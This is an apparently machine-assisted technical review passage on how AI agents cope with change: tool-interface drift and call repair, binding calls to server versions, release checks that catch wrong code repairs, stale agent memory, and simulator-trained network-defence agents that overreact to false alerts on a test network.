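The model formed one call from the original interface and another from the changed one. A validator, which is ordinary software, then checked the second call for a tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If the call failed this check, the model received the conversation again, along with its faulty call, a list of the errors and a short summary of the tool's current fields. Where the model provider allowed it, the system forced the model to call that same tool. If the faulty call had no tool name, the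 model first chose again from the available tools.

With the changed interfaces, Qwen3.5-9B formed the correct call in 71.7% of DICE tasks and 58.0% of BFCL tasks. Repair raised these rates to 81.3% and 80.5%. The changes broke 22 DICE calls and 45 BFCL calls that the model got right with the original interface. Repair recovered 19 and 33 of these, and it broke none of the calls that were already correct. It also fixed 10 DICE calls and 12 BFCL calls that the model got wrong before the change, so only part of each gain came from reversing the effects of the interface changes.

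In separate runs, sending the same prompt again scored only 72.7% on DICE and 61.0% on BFCL, so most of the improvement from repair seems to come from the list of errors. Repair ran on 16% of the DICE calls and 32% of the BFCL calls, and increased the text the model processed by 33% and 47%, respectively.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each kind of drift separately on DICE.

| Change | Original interface | Changed interface | After repair |
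|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Field names and order | 76.7% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 81.7% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |

Renaming fields did little harm, probably because the model read the new schema just before each call. The distractor tool caused most of the harm. However, every DICE task originally had only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the distractor was added. Adding one tool to a catalogue of fifty might do less harm.

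The distractors rarely led the agent to make a complete call to the wrong tool, as it does in the refund example. Of the 67 calls that drift broke in the two benchmarks, 65 were invalid or incomplete, and the other two contained a wrong value. This helps explain why repair worked so well, since the validator can't flag a complete call to the wrong tool, such as `issue_credit`. An agent that chose plausible wrong tools more often would benefit less from repair.

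The results for other models on BFCL varied widely.

| Model | Changed interface | After repair | Broken calls recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0% | 80.5% | 33 of 45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63.5% | 84.5% | 33 of 38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 63.5% | 66.5% | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 86.0% | Not reported |

Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool name, and in 43 cases the system found no tool to repair the call with. GPT-4o-mini had scored 86.5% with the original interface, so it had little to recover. Its gain from repair was not statistically significant.

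Small losses on each call can add up to a large loss over a whole task. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks that needed 4.37 tool calls on average. A language model rewrote the servers' source code using 11 kinds of change taken from real version histories, from rewording a description to replacing a tool. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools severely reduced performance, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini lost 2.9% of its original score on single calls. An agent that independently lost that much on every call would lose about 12% over 4.37 calls.

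Real changes also tend to come in groups, because a new field may need a new database column and changes to several tools. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark generator for online shopping and airline booking. The generator represents these dependencies as a graph, so a change to one part updates the others that rely on it.

### Calls that change meaning before they run

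Suppose the $25 refund needs a manager's approval, and the shop changes the unit of `amount` from dollars to cents while the call is waiting. The manager approves $25, the server accepts the call, and the customer receives 25 cents. Validation doesn't catch the error, because the call is valid under both versions. Kim and Kang call this schema-epoch drift and reproduced it with released software.

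GitHub's MCP server has a tool for creating code repositories. If an agent omits the optional field `private`, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 a public one. Kim and Kang formed calls from version 1.4's description and sent them to version 1.3, as can happen when a company reverses an update. The older version requested a public repository, though a local recorder captured the requests, so no real repository was created. In the older version of Microsoft's Azure server, omitting a field similarly left a resource open to the public network.

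The code that handles a tool's calls can change while the tool's description stays the same. Kim and Kang list DBHub, a database tool, among the servers where this happened. Version 0.22.2 accepted a call that altered a supposedly read-only database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call.

They also tested a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a tool made for the experiment. While calls waited for permission, the server changed the default recipient and announced the update. All 12 waiting calls used the new recipient.

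An agent can avoid some of these failures by setting every field explicitly. Calls with `private` set to true stayed private on both GitHub versions. But explicit values don't protect against a change of units, and the agent still can't choose which version handles its call. When Kim and Kang relied on prompting alone, 9 of 16 completed calls reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen.

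The proposed solution binds each tool call to a server version. When the model forms a call, the host saves the tool description and the identity of the server version behind it. A gateway then sends the call only to that version, and a final check confirms the version just before the action. If the version has been withdrawn, the simplest policy is to reject the call and have the agent form a new one.

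Rejecting every waiting call wastes those that would have been harmless, so the host can also name one replacement version when the model forms the call. The replacement qualifies only if

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects

Software uses the replacement tool's source code to predict the effects of a particular call, then checks that they fall within what the host or an approver allowed. The prediction must also cover everything the code will do, which depends on a profile of the tool that a person has written and reviewed.

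Kim and Kang compared this policy with others on GitHub calls formed under version 1.4, after that version had been retired and only version 1.3 was available. Half of the calls set `private` to true and half omitted it.

| Policy | `private` set to true | `private` omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original version only | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |
| Reject the replacement for all calls | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |
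| Accept the replacement for all calls | 3 of 3 ran | 3 of 3 ran, all public |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |

Three repetitions are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, but they show that the mechanism can separate safe calls from unsafe ones within the same update. Someone has to write a profile for each tool, and Kim and Kang wrote four. These profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the system referred the other three for review because developers had reorganised the code. The checks added less than a millisecond on a single computer, but throughput fell to 63% of the normal rate on a busy three-machine system.

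### Repairs that pass the checks

When a tool changes, a person or an agent sometimes has to rewrite the code that calls it. If the shop's refund tool now requires whole cents, a programmer might multiply the dollar amount by 100 and drop anything after the decimal point. This works for $25, but standard floating-point arithmetic turns $19.99 into 1998.9999999999998 cents, so the customer receives $19.98. The new code would still pass a test with a $25 refund.

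Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often this sort of test accepts a wrong repair. They built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. One Python update, for instance, made the function that adds up numbers more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals already stored in a ledger.

In the main experiment, each repair was a choice among prepared pieces of code. This let Chen and colleagues run every possible repair against hidden tests of the original requirement. They then asked how many wrong repairs would pass various release checks.

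| Inputs used in the release check | Wrong repairs that passed | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Plus one edge case written from the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Plus up to three cases written by a language model | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, without cases the model marked as no longer applicable | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The edge case works because it tests the behaviour that the release note describes. For example, a refund of $19.99 tests the change to cents. GPT-5.6 Luna, the language model that wrote the extra cases, had access to the release note and the visible requirements but not the code or the hidden tests. It also marked cases as ones where the old output no longer had to hold. Removing the marked cases more than doubled the share of wrong repairs that passed, because many of those cases exposed the change.

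The 41.0% figure covers all possible wrong repairs and depends on which pieces of code are available. It fell to 27.8% with a larger selection, because most of the added mistakes were obvious on typical inputs. When the researchers added mistakes designed to look right on typical inputs, 16.8% of those still passed with the edge case included.

In a further test, models wrote whole programs. Adding the edge case reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 65.3% to 11.3% for Qwen3.6. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. Only 23 of Luna's 199 programs that ran cleanly were wrong, so the estimate is rough, but its rarer mistakes seem to have been harder to catch.

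The models' own tests were a poor substitute. They rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, because the models had got the expected outputs wrong. For the release checks, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the old program on the old software and recording its output. Their tasks included no web services, and they wrote both the edge cases and the hidden tests themselves, so the figures may not apply to tools that an agent calls over a network.

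### Outdated memories and documentation

Some agents store past calls to reuse later. If the shop's agent has saved `amount = 25` as a successful way to refund $25, reusing that call after the change to cents will refund only 25 cents. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that the share of invalid records grows as interfaces change, and that developers rarely add version tracking or schema checks to stored calls. False beliefs can also persist because the agent stops testing them. An agent that wrongly concludes that a field always causes errors will stop using it and never find out that it works.

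Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the model the current interface for each call, so the small loss they found when fields were renamed may not apply to an agent that relies on memory. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) identifies an untested case in which a tool changes while the agent's memory still contains the old interface.

A developer could store a tool's version number or a fingerprint of its schema with each remembered call, and have the agent recheck the call when either changes. MCP's version number would not work for this because it identifies the communication protocol, not the tool's release. A schema fingerprint would not detect a change to the tool's handler that leaves the schema unchanged.

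Wu, Meij and Yilmaz proposed in 2026 that agents themselves revise tool descriptions as developers add, change or withdraw tools. Better descriptions can help. In one set of tests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B a clear summary of the current fields before its first attempt, and it scored 81.0% on BFCL with changed interfaces, compared with 64.0% without it. They treat this result as an upper limit because the tests supplied the correct tool. Rewording also carries a risk, since earlier research they cite found that small edits to a description can greatly change which tool a model prefers.

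However, an agent needs a reason to revise a description, and a silent failure may not provide one. If the server reports success after every 25-cent refund, the agent may keep sending 25 until a customer complains.

Each adaptation therefore covers a different part of the refund example.

| Adaptation | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | An old field name or a missing tool name | A valid call to the wrong tool, or a valid number in the wrong units |
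| Version records in memory | A stored call from before a recorded update | A change that the provider makes without updating the version or schema |
| Revised documentation | An outdated example, or two descriptions that overlap | A change that nobody has noticed |
| Binding a call to a version | A change to cents while the call waits for approval | A call that was already wrong when the agent formed it |

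### Learning from a period of overlap

If old and new fields are both available for a while, a model can learn how they relate. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) developed this idea for sensors that wear out. People usually install new sensors before the old ones fail, so for a short time each observation has both sets of readings.

Let x_old and x_new be the two sets of readings for one observation. During the overlap, the method finds the matrix M that makes Mᵀx_new as close as possible to x_old, measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution is

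M = (Σ x_new x_newᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x_new x_oldᵀ

where the sums run over all observations in the overlap. Suppose the shop's records briefly show refunds in both units, one as $25 and 2,500 cents and another as $40 and 4,000 cents. With one field on each side, M is just a number:

M = (2,500 × 25 + 4,000 × 40) / (2,500² + 4,000²) = 0.01

The method has recovered the conversion from cents to dollars, so a model trained on the old fields can keep working after they disappear, using values reconstructed from the new ones.

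Meanwhile, a second model learns directly from the new fields. It starts with little data but doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Hou and colleagues combine the two predictions in a weighted average, and after each prediction they reduce the weight of a model according to its error. If each error lies between 0 and 1 and the error measure is convex, then over T predictions

total error of the combination ≤ total error of the better model + √(T ln 2 / 2)

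The extra term is at most 18.6 for 1,000 predictions, or about 0.019 per prediction, and falls to about 0.006 per prediction for 10,000. A company therefore doesn't have to know in advance which model will do better. But the guarantee is only relative, so the combination can still be poor if both models are. The method also needs the correct answer after every prediction, but a shop may learn of a wrong refund weeks later or not at all.

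Hou and colleagues' second version uses one model for each prediction, usually the one with the higher weight. This avoids averaging in a bad prediction from the new model while it has little data, or from the old one if errors in the reconstructed values build up. Both versions assume that all the old fields disappear at the same time. *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2020) mentions a later method for fields that disappear at different times.

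Without an overlap, the sums that define M contain no observations, so every possible M fits the data equally well. An overlap can also be too short. If the new records have 20 fields, the formula needs at least 20 linearly independent observations, because otherwise the first matrix has no inverse.

The shop could guess the conversion by comparing average refunds before and after the change, but the guess would be wrong if its prices had also changed. If the average went from 30 to 3,000, a factor of 100 would seem likely. But if the shop had also begun to sell more expensive goods, the new average might be 6,000. The same reasoning would then give a factor of 200, and the agent would send 5,000 cents instead of 2,500 for a $25 refund. As in Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the unlabelled data fit more than one explanation. Hou and colleagues mention separate research on cases with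 no overlap in time but some fields in common, which need different methods.

The release checks that Chen and colleagues used also depend on a period when both versions run, because the expected outputs come from the old software. A company that uses another firm's web service can no longer get those outputs once the provider shuts down the old version. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with MCP servers and simulated updates because many old versions no longer ran. While both versions are running, a developer can send the same read-only requests to each and compare the answers. Testing refunds this way requires a test account, because a real customer would be paid twice.

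## Network-defence agents moved from a simulator to a test network

A network-defence agent watches a company's computers for signs of intrusion and can shut down or isolate any that seem to be under attack. Like a tool-calling agent, it depends on a system that other people keep changing, in this case a network where staff add and remove computers. It also faces attackers who choose their own route through the network, and employees whose ordinary work can look like an attack.

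Researchers usually train and test these agents in a simulator. In 2026, a team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology moved simulator-trained agents to a test network of 37 virtual machines, which are software-based computers that run real operating systems. Against one of the two attackers, every agent did worse than a defender that did nothing.

### How an agent learns to defend a network

The simulator contains a model of the network, an attacker and usually some ordinary users. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of alerts, and chooses an action, such as restoring a computer from a clean copy. It then receives a reward. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give a typical example: −2 for a compromised computer, −1 for restoring a computer and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Training gradually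 adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The rewards determine how readily the agent acts on a doubtful alert. Suppose the 2-point penalty recurs at every step until the agent restores the computer, and γ is 1. With one step left, restoring the computer increases the expected total reward only if the chance that it is compromised exceeds 55%. With ten steps left, the threshold is 5.5%. An agent trained with these rewards learns to act on weak evidence when many steps remain.

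Simulators let an agent make its early mistakes quickly and harmlessly. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes the software in which the KTH agents learned. The team built it because taking actions and collecting data on the test network was too slow for the agents to learn there directly.

### Why one more computer breaks the agent

Many defence agents use a simple neural network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs. In Yawning Titan, a deliberately basic simulator, the agent receives two pieces of information about each computer: how vulnerable it is and whether the attacker has compromised it. The agent can make a computer less vulnerable or restore it. A network of 10 computers therefore needs 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and an eleventh computer raises both to 22. The old neural network cannot accept the longer input. If its first layer has 64 units,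 each connected to every input, that layer would have to grow from 1,280 weights to 1,408, and the 128 new weights would be untrained.

The list of actions also becomes very long. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed simulator, CybORG, and trained separate agents for each of four network sizes. An agent had 178 possible actions on a network of 16 computers and 673 on one of 61, or 11 for each computer plus 2 for the whole network.

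A developer could leave spare slots in the input for future computers, but each slot also needs a stable meaning. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) trained some fixed-input agents on a single random network and others on a new random network in each episode. The number of computers, and therefore the length of the input, stayed the same within each test. The agents learned well on the single network but poorly on the changing ones. In each new network, a given slot described a different computer with different neighbours, so what the agents had learned about that slot did not carry over.

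### Describing the network as a database

Instead of a numbered list, the agent can receive a database of facts about typed entities. Nyberg and Johnson (2025), in *Vejde*, present a software library for building agents of this kind, which the KTH team later used. On the test network, some of the facts about a file server looked roughly like this:

`Availability(files) = 4`
`Connection(files, rule_1)`
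`Restricted(rule_1)`
`AttemptUseVulnerability(files)`

The first fact is a rating, from 1 to 5, of how important it is to keep the server running. The next two mean that the server has a connection rule and that the rule is blocking traffic. The last records an alert about a possible attempt to exploit a vulnerability. A new computer adds more facts of the same kinds.

Vejde turns these facts into a graph with separate nodes for facts and entities. Lines connect each fact to its entities and record the order in which the entities appear, so that "A connects to B" differs from "B connects to A".

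Next, each entity needs a description in numbers. It starts with a vector, or list of numbers, that depends only on its type and not on its name, so two staff computers called `ap01` and `ap02` start out identical. The vectors then change through message passing. In each round, entity u receives messages from the facts that mention it and updates its vector h:

new h(u) = φ(h(u), max of the messages from facts that mention u)

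φ is a small neural network, and the maximum is taken separately for each number in the messages. The facts then update their vectors from the entities they mention. After one round, a server's vector reflects its own alerts, and after two it also reflects alerts on directly connected entities. The KTH agents used four rounds and summed the messages instead of taking the maximum.

Each round uses the same weights for every entity, so the neural network stays the same size however many computers there are. However, the agent cannot distinguish two entities with the same type and the same pattern of facts around them. For example, it can treat the finance director's laptop differently from an otherwise identical one only if something in the database reflects who owns it.

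Finally, the agent chooses an action and then a target:

P(action, entity) = P(action) × P(entity | action)

For each action, the agent scores every entity and converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. In an invented example, three computers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "shut down", which gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The agent can act on a new computer without retraining. If a fourth joins with a score of 1, the same weights give probabilities of 53%, 20%, 7% and 20%.

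An agent that can produce an answer for a new network may still answer badly. Nyberg and Johnson tested Vejde on eight planning problems, such as controlling lifts and traffic lights, with ten versions of each. They trained it on some versions and tested it on the rest. On the versions it had not seen, its average score was 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of fixed-input agents trained on those versions. The difference was not statistically significant.

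Results varied widely between problems. In SysAdmin, the problem closest to network defence, the agent decides which computers to reboot. Vejde scored 0.75 on it, and the fixed-input agents scored 0.89. On the lift problem, Vejde scored 0.00 when trained by reinforcement learning, but 0.87 when trained to copy the choices of a planning program. The design could therefore represent a good policy that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

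### Two other designs

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, describe a design called TERLA. It also turns the network into a graph, but then adds up the information about all the computers to produce a single summary of 70 numbers. The agent uses this summary to choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary code then finds the computer that fits the description.

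This keeps the list of actions short, but the agent cannot choose which computer to act on. If three computers show equally strong signs of an attack, the code picks the first one it finds, even if another is the payroll server. Dudman and Bull note that their simulator gave no information for setting priorities, and suggest that a more detailed one could support better targeting.

The researchers tested TERLA in CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition set in the CybORG simulator. Five agents defend separate parts of a network. Four of the agents defend 16 computers each, and the fifth defends 48. The attacker starts in a part that no agent defends.

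| Defender | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five standard fixed-input agents | −2,825 |
| Five separately trained TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five places | −2,048 |

The shared agent probably did best because it learned from all five parts of the network at once. It was tested on those same parts, so the result shows that one neural network can handle parts of different sizes, but it doesn't show that the agent can defend an unfamiliar network. The strongest entries in the original competition also did better than standard fixed-input agents.

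Symes Thompson and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It encodes each computer separately, lets every computer's description influence the others, and then selects an action and a computer. Because it makes these two choices independently, if it were equally likely to restore computer A and protect computer B, sampling from its probabilities would sometimes restore B instead.

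Symes Thompson and colleagues trained agents on random networks of 10, 20 or 40 computers and tested each agent on all three sizes. The reward was the average percentage of computers that the attacker had not compromised. On networks of 40, the agents trained on 10 and 40 computers both scored 97.6, and the agent trained on 20 scored 95.5. The researchers describe 95.5 as slightly lower, but it means that the attacker held an average of 1.8 of the 40 computers instead of about 1.0.

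The test was also easier than it sounds. The agents saw only each computer's vulnerability and whether it was compromised, not how the computers were connected, so a new layout changed the attacker's possible routes but not the kind of information the agents had to interpret.

| | Vejde | TERLA | Entity-based Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the network's layout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Describes the network with | One vector per entity | One summary of 70 numbers | One vector per computer |
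| Chooses the target computer | Neural network | Fixed rule | Neural network |
| First tested on | Eight planning problems | CAGE Challenge 4 | Yawning Titan |

A graph-based agent can still depend on a particular kind of layout. In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025), agents performed about as well on networks of sizes they hadn't been trained on as agents trained for those sizes. But all the networks had the same arrangement of subnetworks, so this doesn't show how the agents would handle a different arrangement.

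### Two hours under attack

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained Vejde agents for 2 million steps in a simulator, then moved them to a test network. The test network ran one step every 30 seconds, so the same training there would have taken nearly two years. In the earlier studies the team found, researchers had trained agents directly on networks of virtual machines, but those networks had fewer than ten computers and the researchers assumed that the layout would not change.

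The test network ran at Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's facility for cyber-security training exercises. It imitated an organisation that tracks aircraft maintenance, orders spare parts and pays salaries. Scripts simulated the staff, who exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, while an administrator sometimes logged in to other machines remotely.

A program called Lore played the attacker for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals without opposition. Its guided configuration ignored computers off the fastest route to the payroll server, while its exploratory configuration chose targets more randomly and had more methods of attack.

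Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down one computer, cut one off from other parts of the network, or wait. The team compared four automated defenders:

- a Vejde agent trained with perfect alerts
- a Vejde agent trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts for each type of attack step
- a hand-written rule that responded to every alert by shutting down or blocking the computer involved
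- a defender that did nothing

The researchers ran 134 episodes, varying the attacker, whether staff were present, and the list of computers. Five people experienced in analysing security logs also defended the network, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one, always with staff present.

### What each mistake cost

An outside party had rated the confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) of each type of computer from 1 to 5. Nyberg and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the cost at each step:

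cost = sum of (C + I) over compromised computers + sum of A over computers shut down + ½ × sum of A over blocked computers

A staff computer was rated 2 for confidentiality and 5 for each of the others. The penalty at each step was therefore 7 if the attacker had compromised the computer, 5 if the defender had shut it down and 2.5 if the defender had blocked it. Over two hours, or 240 steps of 30 seconds, these penalties add up to 1,680, 1,200 and 600.

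The table gives the average total for each defender, written as a negative number so that scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Agent trained without noise | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
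| Agent trained with noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
| People | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

Against the exploratory attacker, the noise-trained agent was the only automated defender that did better than doing nothing. With staff present, it led by 2,278 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745 because in some episodes it let the attacker into the staff computers. With roughly eight episodes in each condition, its average has a standard error of about 1,700, so chance could explain the lead. The agent also did better without staff, by 3,241 points, which makes the lead more convincing.

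The two people who faced the exploratory attacker did far better than any agent, and both clearly beat doing nothing. Of the three who faced the guided attacker, only one clearly beat doing nothing. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap of more than 5,000 points between the people and the noise-trained agent against the exploratory attacker is too large to dismiss.

### Why ordinary staff did so much harm

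The totals with staff present show where the agents went wrong.

| Defender | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Agent trained without noise | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
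| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

All the agents reduced the damage from the attack, but their defence costs were too high. Against the guided attacker, the agent trained without noise had a defence cost equivalent to shutting down almost ten staff computers for the full two hours. The people had a defence cost equivalent to shutting down less than one computer for the same time.

Nyberg and colleagues measured false alerts by running the network without an attacker. Each type of attack step had an average 1.7% chance of a false alert per step without staff and 3.3% with them. At 3.3%, each type would produce about eight false alerts over 240 steps. The team had written the rules that turned log entries into alerts to miss as little as possible, which made false alerts more likely. Intrusion detectors often become less accurate when moved to another network, which can add to the problem.

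Acting on a single false alert could greatly reduce an agent's score because the agents had no command to restart or unblock a computer. A mistaken shutdown in the first minute took almost 1,200 points off the score by the end. The people had the same two commands but were better at recognising which alerts to ignore.

The agent trained without noise had learned in a simulator where every alert was real, so it made sense to respond at once and protect neighbouring computers too. On the test network, this meant that a false alert led the agent to act on other computers as well as the one that triggered it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this is why the agent performed worse than the hand-written rule, which acted only on the computer named in the alert.

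Training with noise made the other agent more cautious. It waited at 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the agent trained without noise. Against the guided attacker with staff present, its defence cost was about 65% lower. Noise in training had similarly prepared customer-service agents for faulty tools. But the false-alert rate on the test network was more than three times the 1% the agent had trained on. Staff activity also has patterns that random noise lacks. For example, an administrator who logs in to several machines may set off related alerts on all of them. Training with a higher false-alert rate or more realistic patterns might help further, but the study did not test either.

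False alerts also distracted the agents from real attacks. An agent could take only one action at a time, and each action on a harmless computer gave Lore another 30 seconds. Against the guided attacker, the presence of staff raised the attack cost from 816 to 1,435 for the agent trained without noise. The cost stayed about the same for the noise-trained agent.

### Why the attacker mattered most

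Nyberg and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor contributed to differences in results. The attacker's configuration had the largest effect for every defender, because it determined how much a defender could gain by acting. The organisation lost about 2,900 points to an unopposed guided attacker and about 11,000 to an exploratory one. A defender that prevented half the damage would save about 1,450 points against the guided attacker, little more than it would lose by shutting down one staff computer for two hours. Against the exploratory attacker, it would save enough to make up for several mistaken shutdowns.

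The effect of staff also depended on the attacker. Against the guided attacker, their presence made the noise-trained agent's score about 80% worse and the other two agents' scores roughly twice as bad. Against the exploratory attacker, scores worsened by only 5% to 14%. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that staff made less difference there because the exploratory attacker already caused many alerts by scanning staff computers, even when it failed to break in.

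A company does not know in advance which kind of attacker it will face. With staff present, the noise-trained agent saved 2,278 points against the exploratory attacker compared with not intervening, but lost 2,929 against the guided one. If both attackers were equally likely, the company would be slightly better off doing nothing than using this agent. People, in contrast, saved 8,000 points against the exploratory attacker and lost 73 against the guided one.

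### How little the topology test shows

Before each episode, the researchers randomly removed computers from the network, choosing among a certificate server, a time server and a print server. The removals had no significant effect on any defender's score. This confirms that the agents could run on a slightly different network without retraining, which a fixed-input agent could not do. The agents also handled changes to the graph during each episode, when the system deleted a computer from the database after an agent disabled it.

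But at most 8% of the machines disappeared, and none of the three was a target for the guided attacker. The subnetwork layout stayed the same, and the team added no computers. With so few episodes, even a moderate effect could have gone undetected. A harder test would add a new department with its own servers, or move the payroll server to another part of the network so that the attacker had to take a different route.

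### Changing the balance of costs

An organisation might care more about stolen data than about interrupted work, or less. Nyberg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores with different weights, using the formula

R(α) = (1 − α) × attack cost + α × defence cost

The paper describes α = 0 as the case in which only availability matters, but its formula leaves only the attack cost at α = 0, so the description reverses the formula. Doing nothing is always best at α = 1, where only the defence cost counts.

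It is simpler to ask how much more serious attacks would have to be for an agent to break even with doing nothing. If k multiplies all attack costs, then

k = defence cost / (attack cost of doing nothing − attack cost with the agent)

For the noise-trained agent against the guided attacker with staff present, k is 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655), or about 3.4, so attacks would have to be more than three times as costly before the agent was worth using. Nyberg and colleagues put the necessary increase at roughly 30%, which is close to the result without staff (k = 1.25) but far too low with staff. For people, k is about 1.1.

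With staff present, k is 0.71 for the noise-trained agent against the exploratory attacker, so the agent would still break even if attacks cost 29% less. This agrees with the study's own estimate.

If an organisation's priorities change, it may not need to retrain the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues combine the trained policy with a second one that favours protecting certain servers:

new policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × protective policy

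In an invented example, the trained policy gives a 10% chance of restoring the customer database and the protective policy gives 70%. With α = 0.5, the chance is 40%. An operator can change α during an attack, or software can raise it when an important server is compromised.

In CybORG, the protective policy alone chose a suitable action at almost every step on networks of 16 to 61 computers. Mujtaba and colleagues designed the policy to favour such actions, so this result was expected, and the policy reduced the agent's performance on its original task. By comparison, agents that had received an extra reward for protective actions during training chose suitable actions about 91% of the time on the smallest network, but almost never on the largest.

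### What makes a better training environment

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in the simulator it trained in and its performance in the real system. Hicks and colleagues divide it into two parts, based on a workshop with 25 specialists in November 2025. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when developers translate a running network into the observations, steps, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning requires.

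The KTH study had examples of both gaps. The virtualisation gap appeared when the team accidentally left the monitoring software off the computer where the attack began on the test network. The agents could neither see what happened on that computer nor shut it down, whereas in the simulator a defender could shut the attacker out completely. Another mistake, an example of the modelling gap, meant that alerts about connections to other subnetworks never reached the agents, although they had missed at most 1% of these alerts in training.

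Hicks and colleagues recommend training against varied attackers, including ones that learn. When Nyberg and colleagues put their trained defenders against a trained attacker in the MAL Simulator, performance fell sharply. Simulated users should also cause realistic false alarms, and developers should base the users' behaviour on real logs where possible.

An agent's observations should come from tools that a defender would have. Workshop participants criticised "magic" observations, such as a list of which computers the attacker has compromised. Yawning Titan gives the agent this information, so a company can learn less from the Transformer's high scores there.

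In many simulators, attackers and defenders take turns and every action lasts one step. CAGE Challenge 4 models time more realistically, since restoring a computer takes five steps and analysing one takes two. Real commands can also fail. On the test network, some never ran because the monitoring system's queues were full, but the agent's database still recorded them as successful. An early version of the blocking command also cut off alerts from the computer it was used on, so the agent could not see what was happening there.

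Testing should go beyond the average reward. Hicks and colleagues recommend repeating training from different random starting points and recording which computers the attacker reaches and where the agent intervenes. A simple baseline can also reveal that the experiment is broken. During some early KTH runs, Lore was malfunctioning, and the researchers thought the agents were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to check that its attacks still worked.

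## Intrusion detectors moved to another network

The KTH agents received alerts generated by hand-written rules. Other network intrusion detectors learn from examples to classify traffic as an attack or harmless. Researchers often report accuracy above 95% for these detectors, but they usually train and test each one on traffic from a single network. On traffic from a different network, many do no better than a program that flags everything.

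### What a detector reads

Most detectors in these studies read flow records, each summarising one communication between two computers. A record usually includes the two addresses, the port numbers (which identify the services involved), the protocol, the start time and duration, and the numbers of packets and bytes. It does not include the content of the messages.

In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) say that a flow record depends on what the two computers did, the conventions of their network, and the settings of the recording software. If one company accepts remote logins on port 22 and another on port 4022, the same file download produces different records. One company's software may also record duration in seconds and the other's in milliseconds.

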